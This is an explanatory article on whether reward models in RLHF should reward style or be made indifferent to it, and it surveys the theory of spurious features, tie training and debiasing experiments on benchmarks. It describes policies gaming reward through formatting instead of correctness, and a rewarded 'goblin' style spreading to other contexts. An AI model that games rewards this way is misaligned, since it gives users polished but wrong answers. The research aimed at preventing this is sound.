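# Whether Style Is a Legitimate Preference or a Bias to Remove from Reward Models

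## What counts as style and how a reward model learns to reward it

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and rates how good the answer is with a single number. Developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a stage of training in which a language model learns to give answers that people prefer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the method to economics, philosophy, optimal control and recent machine learning.

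Many reward models respond to style as well as content, giving higher scores to answers that are longer, use lists and bold type, or open with a cheerful exclamation. Some researchers treat this as a bias and train reward models to ignore style. Others argue that style is part of what people want, so a reward model that ignores it measures the wrong thing. The disagreement is hard to settle partly because the data used to train reward models contain almost no information on why people chose one answer over another.

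### Style and substance

The substance of an answer is what it says: its facts, reasoning, completeness and advice. Its style is how it puts them, which includes length, formatting, tone and register (the level of formality). Suppose someone asks how to soft-boil an egg. One answer is a plain paragraph:

> Boil the egg for six minutes, put it in cold water for one minute, then peel it.

Another has numbered steps:

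> 1. Boil the egg for six minutes.
> 2. Put it in cold water for one minute.
> 3. Peel it.

And another is long and cheerful:

> Great choice! A soft-boiled egg is such a treat, and the good news is that anyone can make one. Start by boiling your egg for six minutes (set a timer!). Next, give it a refreshing one-minute dip in cold water. Now for the fun part: peel it and enjoy!

A cook who follows any of these versions does the same things in the same order, so their substance is nearly the same. The cheerful version differs slightly in substance because it also includes advice to set a timer.

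In real data, the differences that are hard to classify as style or substance are larger. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied pairs of answers on which human annotators disagreed and sorted the causes into ten categories. They grouped verbosity, format, complexity and aesthetic taste under response style. Their example of verbosity is a question about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One answer is a 356-word list of factors to consider, and the other is a 53-word reply that it depends on the person's taste. If the long answer raises considerations that the short one leaves out, then by the definition above the two also differ in substance.

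Researchers measuring style across thousands of answers mostly resort to counting. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) uses five measures: characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold-type markers, and the share of the answer's words that also occur in the question. These are exact and easy to compute, but a character count cannot distinguish padding from content.

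### From preference pairs to a score

A reward model learns from preference pairs. Each consists of two answers to one prompt, with a label for the one that a person, or another AI model, preferred. Call the prompt $x$, the preferred answer $y^+$ and the rejected answer $y^-$, and write $r(x,y)$ for the score. Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns the difference between two scores into the probability that one answer wins:

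$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

When two responses have equal scores, the model gives each a probability of one half of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring response's probability to about 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to make the observed labels as probable as possible, by minimising $-\log \sigma(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))$ over all the pairs. Pairs that the model ranks wrongly have the largest effect on the parameters. The predictions depend only on differences between scores, so a single score has no meaning by itself, and adding ten to every score would leave the predictions unchanged.

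Nothing in the formula refers to quality, so any feature that helps predict the labels can get a weight. Suppose both answers in every pair have the same substance, but one uses numbered steps and the other is a paragraph, and annotators pick the steps 60 times in 100. The best fit gives numbered steps a bonus of $\log(60/40)$, about 0.41 points. If the data are all recipes, the reward model may well add the same bonus to numbered steps in other kinds of writing, such as a letter of condolence.

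*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes this problem in ordinary training sets. If most winning answers share a polite tone or a lot of detail, a Bradley-Terry reward model may give those features more weight on all prompts, including those where they are irrelevant. Mathematics is a bad case because detail is visible on the surface but correctness takes real checking, so the model uses detail as a proxy for correctness. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) examines a reward model fitted to the Skywork-Reward-Preference dataset and reports that surface cues in that dataset do predict which answer people chose, so using them helps the model predict the labels.

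In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) derive general conditions under which this happens. They separate the features that affect an answer's true usefulness from those that do not, and solve for the weights that training settles on. Their analysis covers direct preference optimisation, a variant of RLHF that skips the separate reward model and fits the language model directly to the pairs with the same logistic function, and it assumes that score differences stay small. Under those conditions, a style feature will generally acquire a weight if it is more common among preferred answers than among rejected ones. Even if it is equally common in both, it will generally acquire a weight if it correlates with something useful, as length does when thorough answers tend to be long. Adding more pairs of the same kind does not remove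 the weight, because it comes from the make-up of the data and would remain even with an infinite sample.

Shinoda and colleagues give an example of where this can lead. They compare two answers to the question of why leaves change colour in autumn: a long one with bold type and several paragraphs that invents an "autumn hormone", and a short, plain one that is correct. A reward model called FsfairX scored the false answer at −3.0312 and the correct one at −3.0468. By the Bradley-Terry formula, that gap gives the false answer a 50.4% chance of winning, so the model barely distinguishes the two answers rather than strongly favouring the false one. But developers also use reward models to choose the preferred answer in new preference pairs, where a lead of a hundredth of a point can produce the same label as a lead of ten points.

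### From the score to the language model

Once the reward model exists, developers train the language model, now called the policy, against it. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Unchecked, this would drive the policy towards whatever strange text happens to score best. Training therefore maximizes the policy's average score minus a penalty that grows as its probabilities move away from those of the reference model, which is the language model as it was before this training. A coefficient, usually written $\beta$, sets the weight of the penalty.

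The effect of a small style bonus depends heavily on $\beta$. The optimal policy for this objective multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to one. If the reference model writes numbered steps half the time and they earn the earlier bonus of 0.41, then with $\beta = 1$ the optimal policy writes them 60% of the time, which matches the annotators' split. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds become $1.5^{10}$, or about 58 to 1, so nearly every answer has numbered steps. Real training may stop well short of the optimum, but this is how a mild preference among annotators can become something the policy does almost every time.

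OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the company trained its models to support an optional "Nerdy" personality in ChatGPT, using a reward signal meant to encourage playful language. An internal audit found that in 76.2% of the datasets, the signal tended to favour answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins over other answers to the same problem. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. OpenAI applied the reward only under the Nerdy prompt, but as mentions of the creatures increased there, they increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without the prompt. Because OpenAI set out to reward a style, the case is evidence about how a policy learns a rewarded style and extends it to other contexts, but it has little bearing on whether annotators' own taste for style is sound.

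### Why people choose the better-styled answer

An annotator who picks the numbered steps over the egg paragraph may do so for any of three reasons. They might simply like lists. The steps might be more useful, because a cook who looks up from the stove can find the right line again. Or the annotator might take the tidy layout as a sign that the writer knew the subject, when the content is no better than the paragraph's or is wrong.

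There is some evidence that taste plays a large part. Zhang and colleagues examined two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which annotators disagreed about the better answer in 39% and 24% of pairs. Verbosity was a factor in 38% of the sampled disagreements in MultiPref and 44% of those in HelpSteer2, format in 20% and 32%, and factual errors or other clear faults in 14% and 24%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preference rather than annotators' mistakes. However, they assigned the causes themselves by reading the answers. They could see that two answers differed in length, but not whether the person who chose the longer one enjoyed it, learned more from it or was merely impressed.

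Style can also have practical uses, which differ from reader to reader. One of Zhang and colleagues' categories covers answers written for different levels of expertise, such as two explanations of Schrödinger's cat, where the better choice depends on how much physics the reader knows. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, observe that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. On that reading, the numbered answer about the egg and the cheerful one could each be more helpful to different people.

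Annotators may mistake style for quality. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that they work under time pressure, from instructions that may be ambiguous, and that they may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. An annotator who doesn't have time to check a proof still has to choose between answers, and may judge them by tone and layout.

Ghafouri and colleagues also raise the possibility that annotators sometimes have no preference at all. People asked for an opinion often form one on the spot or give an answer that doesn't reflect any real opinion. They propose testing whether annotators choose consistently when they see the same item again or the same question reworded. This should catch much of the noise, but it would miss an annotator whose trust in bullet points is misplaced but consistent.

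The label in a preference pair records only which answer won, not why the annotator chose it. The numbered steps earn the same 0.41 points whether the 60 annotators liked them, used them or were fooled by them. A few studies also ask for reasons. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) asked annotators whether they found their chosen answer more helpful, more accurate, more concise, less harmful or better in some other way. Even those responses would not reveal the hardest case, in which an annotator fooled by a confident tone sincerely ticks "more accurate".

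### Tie pairs, spurious features and style invariance

Moya and colleagues define a tie pair as two answers to the same prompt with equal utility. In practice, developers make these pairs by changing the style while keeping the substance fixed, then add them to the training data so that the reward model learns to score both answers alike. The developer decides that these answers are tied, but annotators also declare ties, and ordinary reward models handle those badly. Zhang and colleagues trained a Bradley-Terry reward model on majority labels from MultiPref and tested it on pairs that most annotators had called tied. On average, the model gave its higher-ranked answer a 66% chance of winning, compared with 79% on pairs where annotators agreed on a winner.

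A spurious feature is one that correlates with preferred answers in the training data but does not make an answer better. Applying this definition requires someone to decide what "better" means. Moya and colleagues call such features spurious "by design" because annotators may respond to them, for example by preferring longer or more formal answers of the same content quality, but they should not determine how the policy behaves. They also assume in their mathematics that human preferences stay the same when only spurious features change. This assumption is compatible with annotators responding to those features only if "human preferences" means something other than the choices annotators actually make, for instance what they would choose on reflection. Much of the dispute over style is about whether it is justified to substitute such preferences for annotators' actual choices.

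A reward model is style-invariant if it gives the same score to answers that differ only in style. *DynaCF* (2026) measures departures from style invariance by rewriting the preferred answer to neutralise its formatting, verbosity and tone while keeping its content. It leaves the rejected answer unchanged and compares the reward model's margin between the two answers before and after the rewrite. The rejected answer's score cancels out, so the absolute change in margin is $|r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^{\text{rewrite}})|$, which is zero for a style-invariant reward model. *DynaCF* separately counts the cases in which the rewritten answer falls below the rejected one, which may never happen even if the margin changes on every pair.

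Some researchers hold that a reward model should reward only substance, not style. Others hold that people want good style as well as good content, so a reward model should reward both. Still others would reward style only where it fits the request and the reader. *EVALUESTEER* (2025), a benchmark, tests whether reward models can judge that fit by giving them a profile of a user's values and style preferences to follow.

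## The case for making reward models indifferent to style

A supporter of indifference can grant that good style has some value and still object to rewarding it during training. If formatted answers in the preference data are better on average, because careful writers tend to format, then a reward model can reasonably favor formatting when it cannot check an answer's content. But a policy trained to maximize that reward can score higher just by formatting its answers, which is much easier than getting them right and may be all it is able to do.

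If a policy solves a mathematics problem once in a thousand attempts and training draws sixteen answers to it, there is a 98% chance that none is correct. About eight of the answers will have numbered steps. When none is correct, a reward model that gives one point for a correct proof and 0.41 points for numbered steps, the bonus from the egg example, scores those eight highest. Training then makes steps more likely and teaches the policy nothing about the proof. In theory, an optimal policy would also write the correct proof, because it adds more reward than the steps do, but training can only reinforce answers that the policy produces.

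When a policy exploits the bonus, it also destroys the correlation that justified it. Formatting was evidence of care only because careless writers left it out. Once the policy formats everything, numbered steps no longer help to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. With a yes-or-no feature the damage is limited, because every answer gets the same bonus and it cancels out of every comparison, though the policy still writes steps where they do not belong. But the policy can keep increasing length, warmth and confidence, and the reward model may, for example, keep rewarding added paragraphs well beyond the lengths that annotators compared.

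*Patterning in Practice* notes that reward models amplify a mild preference for longer answers into a strong correlation between length and score. It cites figures for open preference datasets in which the longer answer won 56 to 63% of the time. The paper also treats style as a test case for alignment, arguing that developers who cannot control something this simple have little reason to expect to control more consequential behaviour. Moya and colleagues include agreement with the user in the same list of surface features as length and formatting, and their mathematics applies equally to all of them.

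### How a style feature gets a weight

Moya and colleagues describe every answer by a list of features. The causal features, $\phi_c$, determine how useful the answer really is, and the rest, $\phi_s$, are spurious. Training adjusts a weight for each feature, and it depends only on the difference between the features of the two answers in a pair, $\Delta\phi = \phi(x,y^+) - \phi(x,y^-)$. If $\tilde\theta$ is the change in those weights from the reference model, direct preference optimisation minimises the average of $-\log\sigma(\beta\,\tilde\theta^\top\Delta\phi)$, which is the Bradley-Terry loss with a weighted sum of feature differences in place of the difference between two scores.

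In general there is no neat formula for the minimum. When score differences are small, though, the logistic curve is nearly straight, and the minimum satisfies

$$\Sigma\,\tilde\theta = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mu$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of $\Delta\phi$, or how much more of each feature the winners have than the losers. The matrix $\Sigma$ is the average of $\Delta\phi\,\Delta\phi^\top$ and captures how the features vary together. The simplest case has one causal and one spurious feature, each scaled so that its squared difference averages one. If $\rho$ is the average product of the two differences, the weight on the spurious feature is

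$$\tilde\theta_s = \frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\mu_s - \rho\,\mu_c}{1-\rho^2}$$

The term $\mu_s$ is what Moya and colleagues call mean spurious bias. In the egg example, the style difference is $+1$ in the 60% of pairs that numbered steps won and $-1$ in the other 40%, so $\mu_s = 0.2$. With $\rho = 0$ and $\beta = 1$, the formula gives a weight of 0.4, close to the exact value of 0.41.

The term $-\rho\,\mu_c$ is correlation leakage. Suppose that long answers tend to be thorough ($\rho = 0.5$) and thorough answers tend to win ($\mu_c = 0.3$), but winners are no longer than losers on average ($\mu_s = 0$). Length then gets a weight of $-0.4$, a penalty, because long answers win less often than their thoroughness predicts and the best fit attributes the shortfall to length. Leakage can therefore make a reward model penalize a style as well as reward one.

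The main theorem is that either route "generically" gives style a nonzero weight, meaning that the exceptions form a set of measure zero. One exception is still important. The two terms cancel when $\mu_s = \rho\,\mu_c$, which happens if annotators choose by the Bradley-Terry formula using the causal features alone. The best fit to unlimited data is then the annotators' own rule, which gives style no weight however strongly style correlates with substance.

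A reward model therefore gives weight to style only when something departs from that ideal. The model may be unable to read a causal feature accurately, such as the correctness of a proof, and so rely on style as a stand-in. Or annotators may respond to style themselves. Both are common, but the first is a stronger case for indifference. Using style as a stand-in for correctness is a mistake on anyone's view, whereas weight that comes from annotators' own liking for style is a mistake only if that liking should not count, and the theorem has no bearing on whether it should. In some of Moya and colleagues' linear simulations, the simulated annotator gives weight to both kinds of feature, which probably resembles real annotators but conflicts with the theory's underlying assumption.

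### Why more data of the same kind does not help

A weight on style does no harm as long as style keeps predicting quality as well as it did in training. To see what happens when it stops, Moya and colleagues compare a training distribution $P$ with a deployment distribution $Q$, in which the causal features behave as before but the spurious ones do not. To first order, the model's average log-likelihood changes by

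$$\frac{\beta}{2}\,\tilde\theta_s^\top\big(\mu_s^{Q} - \mu_s^{P}\big)$$

If the link between style and quality disappears, the weight on style adds noise to every judgement. A model trained on data where correct programs were verbose will underrate a short correct one. If the link reverses, as it might when beginners submit code that is both verbose and wrong, the weight raises the score of the worse answer.

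They then divide the model's shortfall at deployment into two parts. Estimation error comes from having a finite sample and shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ pairs. Shift error comes from the weight that training would reach even with unlimited data, so increasing $n$ does not change it. In a simulation with 200 to 50,000 training pairs, accuracy on familiar data rose slightly with sample size. On data where the spurious features had changed sign, accuracy levelled off just below chance.

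The theory assumes a shift from $P$ to $Q$, and in many applications one might doubt that the shift will be large. A large shift is harder to doubt in reinforcement learning, because training constantly pushes the policy to write answers whose style scores well whatever their content. This is the best reason to think a harmless-looking weight on style will not stay harmless. The argument is not part of the theorem, however, and how much damage a given policy does this way is an empirical question.

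### What the theory assumes about style

Everything above assumes that changing only the spurious features leaves human preferences unchanged. Moya and colleagues call this invariance and do not argue for it. The equation $\Sigma\tilde\theta = (2/\beta)\mu$ does not justify it either, because it treats both kinds of feature alike. Swapping the labels $c$ and $s$ turns the formula for the spurious weight into the formula for the causal one. The weight on $\phi_s$ counts as an error only because of the invariance assumption.

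If a cook really does find numbered steps easier to follow at the stove, the steps belong among the causal features, and the weight of 0.4 is a roughly correct estimate of their value. The theory shows only that if a feature has no value, ordinary preference training will usually reward or penalise it anyway, and a larger sample will not fix that. One has to determine whether formatting has value before applying the theorem.

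### Tie training

If the fault lies in the make-up of the data, changing the make-up should help. Moya and colleagues propose adding tie pairs with random labels, so that the formatted answer wins half the time and the plain one wins the other half. Let $m$ be the margin by which the model scores the formatted answer above the plain one. Averaged over the two possible labels, the loss on a tied pair is

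$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[-\log\sigma(m) - \log\sigma(-m)\big]$$

At a margin of $m = 0$, both terms and their average are 0.693. At $m = 1$, the loss is 0.313 when the label agrees with the model and 1.313 when it disagrees, for an average of 0.813. At $m = 2$, the average is 1.127. A larger margin always raises the loss on labels that disagree by more than it lowers the loss on labels that agree, so training pushes the margin towards zero from either side and then stops. If the plain answer is always labelled better, training has no such stopping point and could continue until the model penalised formatting.

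In the egg example, numbered steps won 60 of 100 comparisons and received a bonus of 0.41. If a developer adds 100 tied pairs with random labels, steps win about 110 of the 200 comparisons and the bonus falls to 0.20. With 300 tied pairs, the bonus falls to 0.10. It never reaches zero while the original comparisons remain in the data, and they have to stay because the tied pairs contain no information about which answers are good.

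Ties work faster when they exaggerate the difference in style. Let $\alpha$ be the share of ordinary pairs in the data, $\lambda_0$ the variance of the spurious features in those pairs, and $\sigma^2$ their variance in the ties. Under simplifying assumptions, the spurious weight shrinks to at most

$$\frac{\alpha\lambda_0}{\alpha\lambda_0 + (1-\alpha)\sigma^2}$$

of its former size. If the variance in the ties is five times as large and ties make up a quarter of the data, that comes to 37.5%. Moya and colleagues' linear simulations followed this curve closely. The causal weights did not simply shrink along with the spurious ones. They moved towards the values that the model would have learned from the causal features alone, and the distance to those values fell to about a fifth of what it had been. The results also held when the tied answers differed slightly in true quality, which matters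 because nobody can make perfect ties.

To test a language model, the team built a synthetic task in which Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, read descriptions of two hotels and picked the better one for a traveller. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined which hotel was better. Street number, floor number, building age, renovation year, chain tier, lobby size and number of employees were irrelevant, but in the training data the better hotel also had the better values of these attributes. To create ties, the team paired hotels of nearly equal quality, gave one the best values of the irrelevant attributes and the other the worst, and chose the winner at random. The test sets kept, removed or reversed the correlation between the irrelevant attributes and hotel quality.

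| Correlation in the test data | Accuracy without ties | Accuracy with ties |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | 92% | 92% |
| Removed | 74% | 83% |
| Reversed | 64% | 87% |

The model trained with ties did better with the correlation reversed than with it removed, probably because it still gave the spurious attributes a small weight. Under reversal, two hotels of similar quality also have similar spurious attributes, so that weight would seldom change which one the model prefers on price and distance. When the attributes are unrelated to quality, two similar hotels can have very different lobbies, so the weight would change the model's choice more often.

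The list of spurious attributes is also odd, because many travellers care whether a hotel was last renovated in 2001 or 2024, or whether it belongs to a premium chain. These attributes have no value in the experiment because Moya and colleagues defined quality to exclude them, which is reasonable for testing the mechanism. But tie training would suppress an attribute just as effectively if travellers did value it. A developer who declares formatting spurious is also excluding an attribute by definition, but for real readers who may value it.

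In the neural network experiment, Moya and colleagues scrambled the causal and spurious features together with a fixed random network, so that the model had no direct access to either. After training on ordinary pairs alone, the model ranked only about 25% of pairs correctly when the spurious correlation reversed, and expanding the training set from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs did not help. When ties made up a quarter of the data, this accuracy rose to about 70%, and performance on familiar data held steady. The benefit appeared only with larger training sets, because estimation error outweighs other effects in small ones. Much of the reliance on spurious features also remained, since the model was still more accurate when those features agreed with true quality than when they conflicted with it. Ties reduced this gap from about 70 percentage points to 45.

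In these controlled tests, the experimenters built in the spurious features. The results support the account of how ties work, but they do not measure how well ties would work for length or tone in ordinary preference data, where style and substance are hard to separate.

### Choosing which ties to use

Making and training on large numbers of ties is expensive, and many of them have little effect. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that shares three authors with the original paper on ties, identifies which ties are worth keeping. The gradient of the tie loss with respect to the margin $m$ is $\tfrac{1}{2}\tanh(m/2)$, so if the model already scores two tied answers equally, the gradient is zero and the pair does not change the model. A tie's effect also depends on the direction in which it moves the weights. Training on a tie changes the weights on several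 features at once, and the ordinary pairs reverse some of those changes, so a badly chosen tie can increase the model's overall reliance on style.

One can estimate in advance how much each tie would reduce the model's reliance on spurious features and keep those with the largest predicted reductions. This requires the curvature of the training loss and a measure of that reliance, both of which take a lot of computation or are unavailable for large models. A method that needs less computation is to score each pair with the current model and keep those with the largest absolute margins. If the style differences in the pool of ties follow a normal distribution of a suitable shape, the expected benefit of a tie with margin $m$ is proportional to $m\tanh(m/2)$, so a tie with a margin of 2 is worth about twelve with a margin of 0.5. In linear models, neural networks and language models, both rules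 matched the reductions from random selection while using fewer ties.

A large margin between two supposedly tied answers may mean that style is affecting the reward model's scores, or that one answer really is better and the scores reflect it. Selecting by margin alone would pick both kinds of pair first, so the method relies heavily on the pairs having been correctly certified as equal.

### Removing style from a reward model without ties

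Other methods leave the preference pairs alone and change the reward model or the weight given to each pair. Researchers usually test them on RM-Bench, a benchmark covering chat, code, mathematics and safety. According to *Patterning in Practice*, each prompt in the benchmark has a better and a worse answer, and each answer comes in three versions: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings, lists and bold type. Pairing every version of the better answer with every version of the worse one gives nine comparisons per prompt. The better answer has the more elaborate style on the Easy split, the styles match on the Normal split, and the worse answer has the more elaborate style on the Hard split.

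A reward model that judged by style alone would score 100% on Easy and 0% on Hard. One that ignored style would score about the same on both, if the rewriting left the content intact. *Patterning in Practice* trained a reward model from Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, which scored 87.6% on Easy, 70.6% on Normal and 42.4% on Hard, where chance would give 50%.

In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) edit the reward model's internal activity as it scores an answer, without retraining the model. They use sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that translate a model's activity into a long list of features. Only a few features are active at once, and many are recognisable to a person. To find the ones that respond to formatting, the researchers had GPT-4.1 mini write 500 answers in Markdown, along with copies in the same words without the markup. They then set to zero the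 ten features that responded most strongly and consistently to the Markdown versions. Most of the features that responded to formatting were in the model's earliest layers, where one would expect it to register asterisks and hash signs.

Across six reward models, the method raised accuracy on Hard by an average of 7.3 points (range 3.4 to 10.3) and lowered accuracy on Easy by 5.1. Sun and colleagues' largest gain, 13.2 points, came from a side experiment on one reward model, in which they picked the features using RM-Bench's own pairs. The method also worked on politeness. When they added phrases such as "glad to help" to the wrong answers in 200 mathematics and coding pairs, a reward model's accuracy fell from 65.5% to 61.0%, and suppressing the politeness features raised it to 66.0%.

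*Patterning in Practice* reweights the reward model's training data. For each preference pair, it estimates how the model's losses on the three RM-Bench splits would change if that pair counted for more. It then solves for weights that should move those losses in a chosen direction, and retrains the model with them. The main target was a higher loss on Easy and a lower loss on Normal and Hard. About 5% of pairs received negative weights, which the method handles by swapping the winner and the loser. Accuracy on Hard rose by 14.2 points and accuracy on Easy fell by 14.0, so overall accuracy hardly changed. RM-Bench supplied both the target and the evaluation, so the figure for Hard is not an independent test. Accuracy fell by 1.4 points on RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark that also played some part in choosing the settings.

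Shinoda and colleagues also intervene while the reward model is scoring. They find neurons whose activity correlates with their five measures of style and fix each at its median value. These neurons make up less than 2% of the total. In the autumn-leaves example, this moves the correct answer 0.06 points ahead of the false one. The method had little effect on RM-Bench, where accuracy on Hard rose by 1.9 points for one reward model and fell by 0.8 for the other. Length calibration, which they tested for comparison, changed the results drastically by estimating how much of each score is due to length and subtracting it.

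Shinoda and colleagues also mention information-theoretic regularisation, which requires retraining the reward model. It penalises the model for retaining more information about an answer than it needs to predict annotators' choices. This should remove information unrelated to those choices, but where style helps predict them, the penalty alone does little to remove it.

| Method | Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
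|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten formatting features set to zero (Sun and colleagues) | Skywork-Reward, 8B | 88.9 → 83.9 | 74.9 → 74.1 | 47.3 → 56.5 |
| The same, with features found from RM-Bench pairs | Skywork-Reward, 8B | 88.9 → 82.0 | 74.9 → 74.4 | 47.3 → 60.5 |
| Average formatting effect subtracted from all activity | Skywork-Reward, 8B | 88.9 → 20.8 | 74.9 → 54.0 | 47.3 → 81.5 |
| Reweighted training pairs (*Patterning in Practice*) | Gemma 2 9B | 87.6 → 73.6 | 70.6 → 69.1 | 42.4 → 56.6 |
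| Style neurons fixed at their medians (Shinoda and colleagues) | FsfairX | 88.4 → 89.0 | 75.7 → 75.7 | 49.8 → 49.0 |
| Length calibration | FsfairX | 88.4 → 59.6 | 75.7 → 74.1 | 49.8 → 80.1 |

The two reward models with the highest scores on Hard favour plain answers rather than being indifferent to style. After length calibration, FsfairX was right 80% of the time when the better answer was plainer and 60% of the time when it was more elaborate. Subtracting the average effect of formatting from Skywork-Reward's activity produced a larger gap in the same direction and also lowered its accuracy on the Normal split, where style is no help. Accuracy on Hard is therefore meaningful only alongside accuracy on Easy and Normal. If a model is becoming indifferent to style, its Easy and Hard scores should converge while Normal holds steady. The reweighted Gemma model achieved this on chat prompts,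 with 65.5% on Easy and 65.9% on Hard, but it barely improved on Hard coding prompts, where accuracy went from 29.1% to 29.4%.

The same model also failed badly on safety prompts that deserve an answer rather than a refusal, where its accuracy on Easy fell by 44.1 points. *Patterning in Practice* traced most of the drop to 2,112 training pairs in which the loser was a short refusal and the winner was at least twice as long. Reweighting had sharply reduced the influence of these pairs, and restoring their normal weight recovered about two-thirds of the lost accuracy. The winners were longer because they answered the question, so a method aimed at length had removed some of the evidence that answering is better than refusing.

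A more detailed target, with separate goals for each kind of prompt, mostly avoided this failure. But it gained less on Hard (10.2 points), and accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by 4.3 points. Whether the extra precision justifies the lower scores depends on how much one trusts each benchmark.

Gains on Hard are good evidence that a reward model is better at resisting style that favours the worse answer. This matters because a policy will otherwise learn to earn reward with well-formatted wrong answers. But the gains don't show that style is worthless. In every RM-Bench comparison, one answer is better in substance, and a judgement counts as correct only if it favours that answer. The benchmark has no pairs of equally good answers that differ only in presentation, so even a perfect score wouldn't show whether readers have good reason to prefer one presentation to another.

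## The case for counting style as something users want

Two answers can contain the same facts, yet a reader may enjoy one more or find it easier to understand and use. Both are reasons against using a reward model that ignores style. Users' choices are evidence of what they enjoy, but users can be wrong about whether a layout helps them, so that question needs experiments.

### Who decides what is pleasant to read

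Users can be mistaken about whether a proof is correct, but it is much harder to see how they could be mistaken about enjoying a warm tone. If 60 of 100 people choose the numbered egg recipe because they like numbered steps, a reward model that predicts an even split mispredicts their choices. Moya and colleagues' invariance assumption is false for these people, and calling the steps spurious dismisses their preference without giving a reason.

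This argument applies only to the weight style gets because people like it, not to the weight it gets as a stand-in for correctness. It also doesn't resolve the worry that a policy will earn reward by formatting answers it cannot get right. Someone who wants style to count could reply that developers should reward it differently, for example only in correct answers. Sixteen failed proofs would then earn nothing for their numbered steps. But this requires a way to check correctness, and for many questions the only one available is the reward model itself.

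The organisers of LMArena, a website for comparing language models, hold that human preferences are essential to building better AI, and they count tone, formatting and emotional resonance as parts of preference alongside helpfulness. Visitors type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models, and vote for one, for a tie, or for neither. Voters are unpaid, ask their own questions and can leave without voting, so they are under less pressure than annotators who must choose before a deadline. However, the organisers have a financial interest in the value of human preferences, since they have raised $100 million for a company based on these votes.

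### Tone in Arena votes

In April 2025, Chen, Chiang and colleagues examined how tone relates to winning on the site, then also known as Chatbot Arena, in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* They had Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, sort the answers in each conversation into five tones, from very negative to very positive. They told it to ignore the user's messages and how cheerful or gloomy the subject was. They also counted emojis and added both measures to a logistic regression that already included length and formatting.

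The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which an answer with the tone on the left beat one with the tone at the top.

| | Very negative | Negative | Neutral | Positive | Very positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very negative | – | 65 | 54 | 40 | 43 |
| Negative | 35 | – | 36 | 29 | 22 |
| Neutral | 46 | 64 | – | 41 | 36 |
| Positive | 60 | 71 | 59 | – | 45 |
| Very positive | 57 | 78 | 64 | 55 | – |

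Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and neutral answers lost to every tone except negative. Even very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time. Chen and colleagues link this to requests such as "Roast me", where the user wants insults. If they are right, the result supports counting style, because these voters preferred a harsh tone they had asked for rather than being swayed by charm.

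In LMArena's posting of the study, the sample of a very negative answer responds to a user who asked when Egypt was transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time. The model replied that this never happened and that the question was nonsense. A voter might well prefer that answer because it is correct. The neutral and negative samples are both wrong. The neutral one was supposed to be a sentence in which each word is one letter longer than the last, but its first three words have one, three and one letters. The negative one puts a girl's number of sisters at seven, when she has one. These samples don't show how common such errors are, but they show how a voter could reject a tone and a mistake together. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their data are observational and that positive answers may also tend to be better.

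The regression partly addresses this problem by controlling for length and formatting. With only tone and emojis included, the coefficient was 0.042 for a very positive tone and −0.046 for a neutral one, a gap of 0.088. Adding length and formatting reduced the gap to 0.054, so they accounted for more than a third of the apparent advantage of a very positive tone. The regression has no measure of whether an individual answer is correct, so some of the remaining gap may reflect quality.

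Chen and colleagues also re-ranked the models with tone, emojis, length and formatting held equal. Grok-3, from xAI, and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell, while Anthropic's Claude 3.7 rose. The shifts show that style affects votes enough to change the ranking. But the original ranking wasn't necessarily wrong, because a voter who enjoyed Grok's manner got something they wanted.

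### Putting a value on style

Economists often infer how much people value the features of a product from the products they choose. Caoui (2025), in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, applies this approach to Arena votes. In slightly simplified notation, the utility that a user gets from an answer is

$$U = \beta \cdot X_{\text{answer}} + \gamma \cdot X_{\text{model}} + \xi + \varepsilon$$

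Here $X_{\text{answer}}$ lists the answer's length, formatting, readability and tone, and $X_{\text{model}}$ lists features of the model that wrote it, chiefly its benchmark scores. The term $\xi$ is whatever else makes that model good or bad, and $\varepsilon$ is chance. The weights $\beta$ and $\gamma$ can vary with the prompt and the user. The user votes for the answer with the higher utility, or calls both bad if neither exceeds zero. If $V$ is utility without the chance term, and the chance term follows the distribution that Caoui assumes, answer A wins with probability

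$$P(A) = \frac{e^{V_A}}{1 + e^{V_A} + e^{V_B}}$$

Dividing the expression for A by the one for B gives odds of $e^{V_A - V_B}$, which is the Bradley-Terry model again. Caoui in effect fitted a reward model with a separate, visible weight for each style feature.

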